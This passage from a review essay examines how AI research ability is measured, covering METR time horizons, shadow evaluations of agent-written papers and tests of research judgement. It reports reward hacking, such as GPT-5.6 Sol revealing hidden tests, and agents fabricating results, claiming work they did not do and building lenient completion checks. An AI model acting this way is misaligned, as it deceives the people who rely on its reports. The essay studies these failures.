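| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

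In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January release gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively, so forecasts based on different starting points soon differ widely.

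The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. Changing the suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

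Even so, growth has been faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the leading 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median forecast within weeks.

### Why the measure is reaching its limit

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs many tasks on both sides of that point. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval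 is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better, but that nobody can say by how much, or whether the apparent acceleration is real.

The problem is less severe for the 80% horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range the suite covers. For the newest models, the 80% figure is probably more trustworthy than the 50% figure, which gets more attention.

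Cheating causes a different problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

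| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

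METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, the result can't be independent evidence for the trend.

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continues on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report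 in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing tenfold in a year.

If a working week means 40 hours, Astra is already at the top end of Cotra's forecast. But most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates, so "a week" here is largely a judgement of how long the work would take a person. METR can now measure stronger models, but with a weaker link to observed human work.

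### From day-long tasks to a day of research

To infer that a model with an eight-hour horizon can be given a day of research, one must assume that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty, that tasks with clear success criteria resemble research, and that a 50% success rate is useful.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the link between task length and difficulty on METR's own data, which cover 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating human time to difficulty in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for the models than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

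Leading models crossed most of the flat stretch during 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and o1, released that December, had one of about 40 minutes. Crossing the flat stretch probably contributed to the 89-day doubling time since 2024. It can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both beyond the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They recommend checking the relationship again as benchmarks add longer tasks, for which METR has the fewest measured human times.

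The human times are also open to question. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's sample of people "exceedingly small" and biased towards its authors' peers. If those people were all twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a model can do a day's work more than it weakens the claim that horizons double every few months.

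Length is a good guide to difficulty only when a task can't be split up. METR describes solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Research contains both kinds of work. An agent with a one-hour horizon could complete months of repetitive experiments if they were independent, while a much more capable agent could still fail at a two-day diagnosis.

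The assumption that these tasks resemble research is harder to defend. Witkin cites differences from real work that METR's own paper acknowledges. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgement they need. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. None involves other agents, so even a very long horizon doesn't measure how well a model can direct them. Epoch AI's example of coordinating five projects with no clear test of success is the kind of work these tasks leave out.

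METR concedes most of this. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. It also says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the human times it uses to measure task length are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code might finish the same eight-hour task in only an hour or two.

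This difference in context partly explains why time horizons appear much shorter for work inside laboratories than on METR's scale. Naam estimates that 80% horizons on real tasks are 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than an extrapolation of METR's results suggests. He also reports that people familiar with a field may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the full factor of ten applies, messier work and other causes would have to explain the remaining factor of three or four. The extrapolation may also be wrong, because it is based on a general capabilities index rather than on METR's tasks.

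Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to verify, because developers can more easily train models on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November results are consistent with this, since models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

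Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a measure based on 50% doesn't address reliability at all. If a program can check the result, though, a researcher could run the agent several times and keep an attempt that worked. Three independent attempts at 50% each would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

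In practice, the attempts aren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would solve at most about two thirds of these tasks. And where no program can check the result, a person has to review each attempt, which could use up much of the day that the agent was supposed to save.

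METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. That seems plausible, but someone handing over a day of work cares about the length of the horizon as well as its growth rate. If we extrapolate using the slope from the earlier example, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about eight minutes at 95% and little more than a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

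METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by Claude Opus 4.6 to put the human cost of each 1% speed-up at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

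Six AI models could then each spend up to $10,000 trying to improve on a highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300, and the higher figure would pay for 22 hours of a person's time at METR's assumed $150 an hour. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The interviews also showed that the contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

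## Open-ended research projects and how they are graded

METR could put a price on each 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun because everyone agrees on what a faster run is. Many research questions have no agreed measure of progress. Suppose someone asks whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that a developer could adjust one at a time. A good answer might be a method for doing so, a proof that no method can work, or experiments showing that the question rests on a false assumption. A paper reporting that nothing worked could be a real contribution, or its author could have given up after testing a few weak ideas. To tell which, a grader has to know what else the author might have tried.

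Some researchers leave that judgement to conference reviewers, and others ask people who have already spent months on the same question. Still others have experts list, before any agent starts, what a successful paper must contain.

### Blind peer review

AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that three of its manuscripts went to double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identity, at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. One success in three is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 1% to 90%, and workshops usually accept work that is more preliminary than main conference papers.

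Intology reported that its system Zochi met a higher standard in 2025, when ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. But people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers. A good answer to reviewers can get a borderline paper accepted, so the acceptance is evidence of what Zochi and its human helpers can do together.

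Peer review was a noisy measure long before agents wrote papers. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and rerunning the review would have reversed about half the acceptances. The last two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and only 12 are on both lists, each has accepted 13 that the other rejected, for a total of 26 disagreements. Conferences have also grown so fast that they match papers to reviewers automatically, often badly, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to check every line.

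Undisclosed rejections make an acceptance even harder to interpret. Developers can easily generate more papers and don't have to report the failures. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The AI Scientist-v2 result is more informative than an acceptance alone because it includes the two papers that fell short, though readers would also want to know how many manuscripts the team generated but didn't submit.

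Reviewers can also miss misconduct, since they normally see only the paper. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes how Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. Both systems made up results when experiments didn't go as expected. They also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said that finding this took "a lot of sleuthing". Jeff Clune, one of AI Scientist-v2's developers, replied that his team doesn't advise anyone to publish the system's output as it stands.

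AI reviewers are cheaper than human ones, but they disagree too. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed five agent-written papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, with an average score of 5.4 out of 10. Muse Wonder gave an average of 4.1, and only three of its ten reviews recommended workshop acceptance without qualification. For one paper, Gemini recommended minor revisions, while Muse Wonder recommended rejection in one review and major revision in the other. The two models did agree on the papers' strengths and weaknesses, rating correctness well above novelty and clarity. Such reviews may therefore be more useful for identifying a paper's weaknesses than for deciding whether to accept it.

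### Shadow evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question thoroughly and could spend days on a single paper. In their shadow evaluations, an agent attempts the main question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper then review the attempt as they would a conference submission. The team published its first results in July 2026 and revised them in August.

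Both papers in the study were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which the team calls Personas, is about whether one can break a language model's persona down into traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The second, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they rely on. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when such a change hurts accuracy. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

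Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics processors and full web access. It could start sub-agents, including one that saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it like a conference referee. The deadline was originally five days. When the agents turned in drafts that this internal referee had rated "Weak Reject", the team gave them a sixth day to run the experiments they had proposed. The team also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked the agents to rewrite each paper to be more readable.

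The authors rejected both papers and were confident in doing so:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. He also thought that the alarm the agent proposed instead repeated earlier work. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, thought that the agent had hand-picked its five traits and measured them in a way that might be circular. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then counted the words typical of that trait in the model's output.

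The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Before the runs, most of the twelve collaborators who made predictions expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Their median estimate of the chance that the agents would produce a paper the authors would accept was 30%. The reviewers were impressed by the literature search and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also thought one result was significant. Earlier work had shown that training a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it misbehave in general, and the agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

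### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out how agents that started with sensible hypotheses wrote such poor papers. They put the failures into five groups. The first is poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable result needs. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and meant to compare three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, with some basic positive results from the first method. Both agents also dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand.

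The second failure was a lack of creativity in responding to criticism. The internal referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The referee's last review of the Personas paper criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". When outside AI reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

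The agents were also bad at abandoning an approach and starting again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it never looked for a seventh and instead wrote a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't exist. It could have given the problem to a sub-agent without describing the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used sub-agents this way.

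The fourth problem was poor use of time and money. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs cost $1,130 and $1,235, well under half the budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the runs went on. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for that alone.

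The study's co-authors disagree about why this happened. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or couldn't let go of an early conclusion. The logs of the agents' actions aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The team then repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, using a setting that coordinates several agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues found no new contribution in the result. But GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a real data set whose contents had shifted over time or place, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

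### How far the result can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such studies. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same failures recurred in all five of their runs, counting two pilots and the repeat. The scores also support their case, because neither paper came close to acceptance. But the study doesn't show how agents would do on more incremental questions, which probably make up a good deal of real research.

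Both reviewers are co-authors of the study. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had his own answer to the question. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. A different expert might not have held that against it. Still, anyone can check that the main text of the Personas paper contained no plots of its results, and the internal referee had independently called the traits hand-picked. The team has released the reviews and invites other experts to judge the Personas paper.

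The team's expectations could also have mattered. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. They would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for later studies.

A reader of that essay objected that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the scaffold, the software around the model, as on the model itself. Eleven of the twelve collaborators had said beforehand that a better scaffold would or might fix a failed run. The OpenClaw bug also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times, and it lost some of its memory each time. The team replies that the Personas agent restarted only five times and did about as badly, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in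 its maker's own scaffold. The second point is more persuasive, though the team had spent much less effort adapting that setup. In the pilots, Opus 4.8 ran without extended reasoning and produced much worse papers, so the way people run these models clearly makes some difference.

Kirgis and colleagues have announced runs on more papers with three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but they don't appear to have published any results yet. Anthropic had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research.

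### Open problems with conditions set in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, from October 2026, of several of those models and some later ones. Agents were given fifteen open problems from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics, materials science and computational chemistry. Each scientist chose one or more of their own papers and proposed a follow-up that could be done entirely on a computer, that nobody had published as far as they knew, and that would be worth publishing if done well.

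In some problems, the agent has to improve on an existing method. About half of the problems are exploratory, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. One example is finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

Nobody knows the answers to these problems, so the scientists specified what a successful paper must establish. Claude Opus 5 drafted instructions and a grading rubric for each problem, and the scientists made 112 corrections. One early draft required a faster way of choosing measurements on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The final instructions define the best outcome as a substantial speed-up on at least four of the five, and require the new method to reach the old methods' final error with at most half as many measurements. Agents see all the conditions before they start.

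The rubric items fall under three conditions. Integrity covers whether the paper's claims match the code and the logs. Completeness covers whether the agent has supplied everything required, and sufficiency covers whether the work meets the scientist's standard. For condition $k$, the score is

$$p_k = \frac{\text{rubric items passed}}{\text{rubric items in condition } k}$$

and a submission is valid only if $p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1$. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

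Nine agents each attempted all fifteen problems. They had no time limit, and the team restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before it considered its work complete. None of the 135 submissions was valid.

| Model | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers passing all integrity items (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of sufficiency items (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
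| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The headline score of zero comes partly from the scoring rule, which requires a paper to pass every item. On a rubric of 30 independent items, a paper with a 98% chance of passing each one would pass them all 55% of the time, but a paper with an 84% chance would do so only about 0.5% of the time. Some items also concern record-keeping, and 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Nobody has tried the problems under the same rules, so it isn't known how often a competent scientist would pass every item. The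 partial scores are more informative than the headline score, and newer models do considerably better on them. Even so, 83 submissions missed scientific targets that the scientists had set, so the failures were not all due to poor record-keeping.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed on integrity as "not honest", which seems too strong for some of them. The most common fault, in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and the code, which can result from carelessness. But 68 submissions claimed work that the agent had not done. Opus 4.8 did this in 9 of its 15 papers, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the same model to misrepresent its results. One possible reason is that Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its sub-agents, and it caught five cases in which a sub-agent had invented or misreported something.

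An AI judge's grades are open to doubt, especially when the judge is also the top-scoring system. To check them, the scientists read three anonymised agent papers for each problem and wrote down their criticisms. The judge agreed with all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had achieved its goal. The rubrics covered 94% of the major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the judge agreed on 83% of those. On broader scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%. In one disagreement, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, while the judge had praised the paper's treatment of the literature.

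This check is better at detecting a lenient judge than a harsh one. It shows that the judge identifies most of what scientists dislike, but it mostly compares criticisms, so an overly harsh judge would probably pass too. None of the papers in the check came from GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's lead rests on its own grading.

### Comparison with verifiable tasks

Both these projects and the automatically scored benchmarks show that agents can set up experiments, repair broken machines and run for days with little help. Their results differ sharply on the quality of the resulting research. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents running Opus 4.8 beat the best human idea on all seven alignment failures compared, but the same model scored 1 and 2 out of 6 in the shadow evaluation.

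Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Chen and colleagues reported the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while Nguyen and Africa each graded one finished paper. An agent that wrote 150 papers might produce a good one, but someone would have to find it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could do this, and that a reliable one could help train better research agents. Their results can't show whether this would work, because the internal referee that rejected two bad papers might have rejected good ones as well.

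The agents in *Into the Unknown* knew every condition in advance, and some problems asked for a measurable improvement. But they received no outside score during the work, so they had to check their own progress. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent trusted that result in every later review.

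Agents show the same habits on verifiable tasks, where the habits do less damage because a benchmark's scoring program exposes a bad result immediately and the agent can try again. Kirgis and colleagues note that on PostTrainBench, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up. ResearchGym also reports impatience and overconfidence.

How much these failures would slow AI development depends on how much of that work can be done by improving measurable quantities. AI as Normal Technology expects rapid progress where a program can check success, such as making existing models faster and cheaper to run, but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research of the kind they tested.

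## Tests of research judgement and of directing other agents

The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising hypotheses early and wrote up weak results. Researchers often use "research taste" for the ability these agents lacked, which is judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before knowing how they will turn out. A finished paper is a poor measure of taste because bugs, a bad scaffold or unclear writing can also make the paper worse. Several groups have therefore tried to test judgement separately from execution.

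### Choosing the next step

Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the session before it got back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

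For a win rate $p$ over $n$ moments, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or a little over four points for both models. The 95% intervals are roughly 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5 and 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview. If we treat the two results as independent, the improvement of 13 points could be anything from 1 to 25. Both models faced the same moments, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Mythos Preview does seem to be better at this, but the test says little about how much better.

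We also can't infer from the win rates whether the models have better judgement than the researchers. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose well 70% of the time, independently. If we look only at the moments when the first chose badly, the second will have chosen well at 70% of them and will look far better. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

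Combining the two sets gives a rough estimate of how often a model would win in ordinary work. If researchers go wrong at a fraction $f$ of their decisions and choose well at the rest, a model's overall win rate is $0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$. This passes 50% only when $f$ is above about 0.68, and few researchers go wrong that often. The calculation slightly understates the models' ability, since a model that proposed the same strong move as the researcher presumably couldn't win. Still, it gives no reason to think a laboratory would do better by letting Claude choose every step.

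The judge may also have been biased. It knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's step, so the comparison may have favoured the model. The judge was also a Claude model. If Claude models share opinions about what makes a good next step, the judge will tend to side with them, and part of the rise from 51% to 64% could come from newer models resembling the judge more closely. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found that models ranking proposed experiments agreed more with models from the same company than with models from other companies. The 20% win rate shows that Anthropic's judge didn't automatically prefer Claude, but it could still have favoured Claude in close cases.

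### Predicting which idea will work

A test of research judgement can use results from completed experiments instead of a judge's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and asked which idea in each pair had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a system on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, all published after its base model's training data ended. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI system.

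Chan and colleagues cite this as an early sign that AI can help to choose research ideas. But working from these descriptions, the experts did no better than guessing, which would give 50%, so beating them takes little skill. They might well do better on a problem they were working on themselves, because they would know the details and could look at early results.

Foster and colleagues built research preference models, which make a similar prediction about competing programs to decide what an agent should run next. They found that language models were unreliable at forecasting an exact score, so they asked the models only which of two candidates was more promising. Their test set has 1,000 pairs from earlier agent runs. The correct answer is the candidate that led to the better result, counting any later versions built on it.

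GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right 64.7% to 67.4% of the time by reasoning alone, and a system that weighed all three models' reasoning reached 69.4%. Small pilot experiments helped much more, raising accuracy to 78.5% with five minutes to run code and 84.0% with four hours. Foster and colleagues report no human baseline. Their scores also don't measure how much models have improved since Wen and colleagues' test, because choosing between two versions of a program is a different problem from choosing between two published methods.

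Better choices improved the agent's results, but the quality of the candidates limits how much selection can help. On AIRS-Bench, the unguided agent had a normalised score of 0.684. Foster and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 0.748 by running all the candidates at each step and keeping the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time against the agent. Reasoning alone closed about 42% of the gap between these scores, and pilot experiments closed about 70%.

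For many questions in AI safety, no benchmark can settle which idea was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead measures whether models agree with experienced researchers about pairs of research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about. On the 92 pairs that remained, Baig and colleagues put agreement between people at 77%, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may be no better than guessing. Experts can be wrong, as the 48.9% they scored on published ideas shows, but there may be no better standard for proposals that nobody has carried out.

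### Planning a series of experiments

Researchers usually make a series of choices: they run an experiment, interpret the results and plan the next one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models do this on eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for pre-training. The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 graphics processor and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the model under test gains no advantage from being a better programmer.

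Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who gave instructions to the same Coder without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. People and models alike had 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours overall. The best human attempt at each problem serves as the baseline, and the main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{processor hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

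Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's final score, has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because gains usually shrink as a run goes on. If an expert gains almost nothing in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month doubling therefore describes how quickly models reach a given result, and would greatly exaggerate the improvement in the results themselves.

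The comparison with people is quite demanding, because it sets a model's average over six runs against the best of about three human attempts. But the Researcher normally gets a score for each submission, which makes the task easier. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld scores on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts didn't try the version without scores, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

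The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also bundled several training runs into each experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Their error was about halfway between the error from simply repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

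Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the experts' submissions or in the 540 model submissions they classified. Most of the experts combined known techniques. A model can therefore match an expert on TasteVal without inventing anything. The result is good evidence that the best models can plan a few days of experiments towards a fixed score.

### Deciding what to investigate

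Kanke let the models choose the research questions. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

The auditors and a separate search for earlier work identified 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that the reviewers, who were also AI models, didn't consider obvious. Of all the experiments, 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written after reading only the paper. The models also tended to have similar ideas. For one paper on faster text generation, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

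The models showed little skill in choosing among their own proposals. A model's first choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model wrote down first, often the most obvious one, did about as well. The ranking had no effect on which experiments ran, so the models may have put less thought into it than they would with a limited budget. Kanke had no human baseline, and two of the three auditors were among the models in the study.

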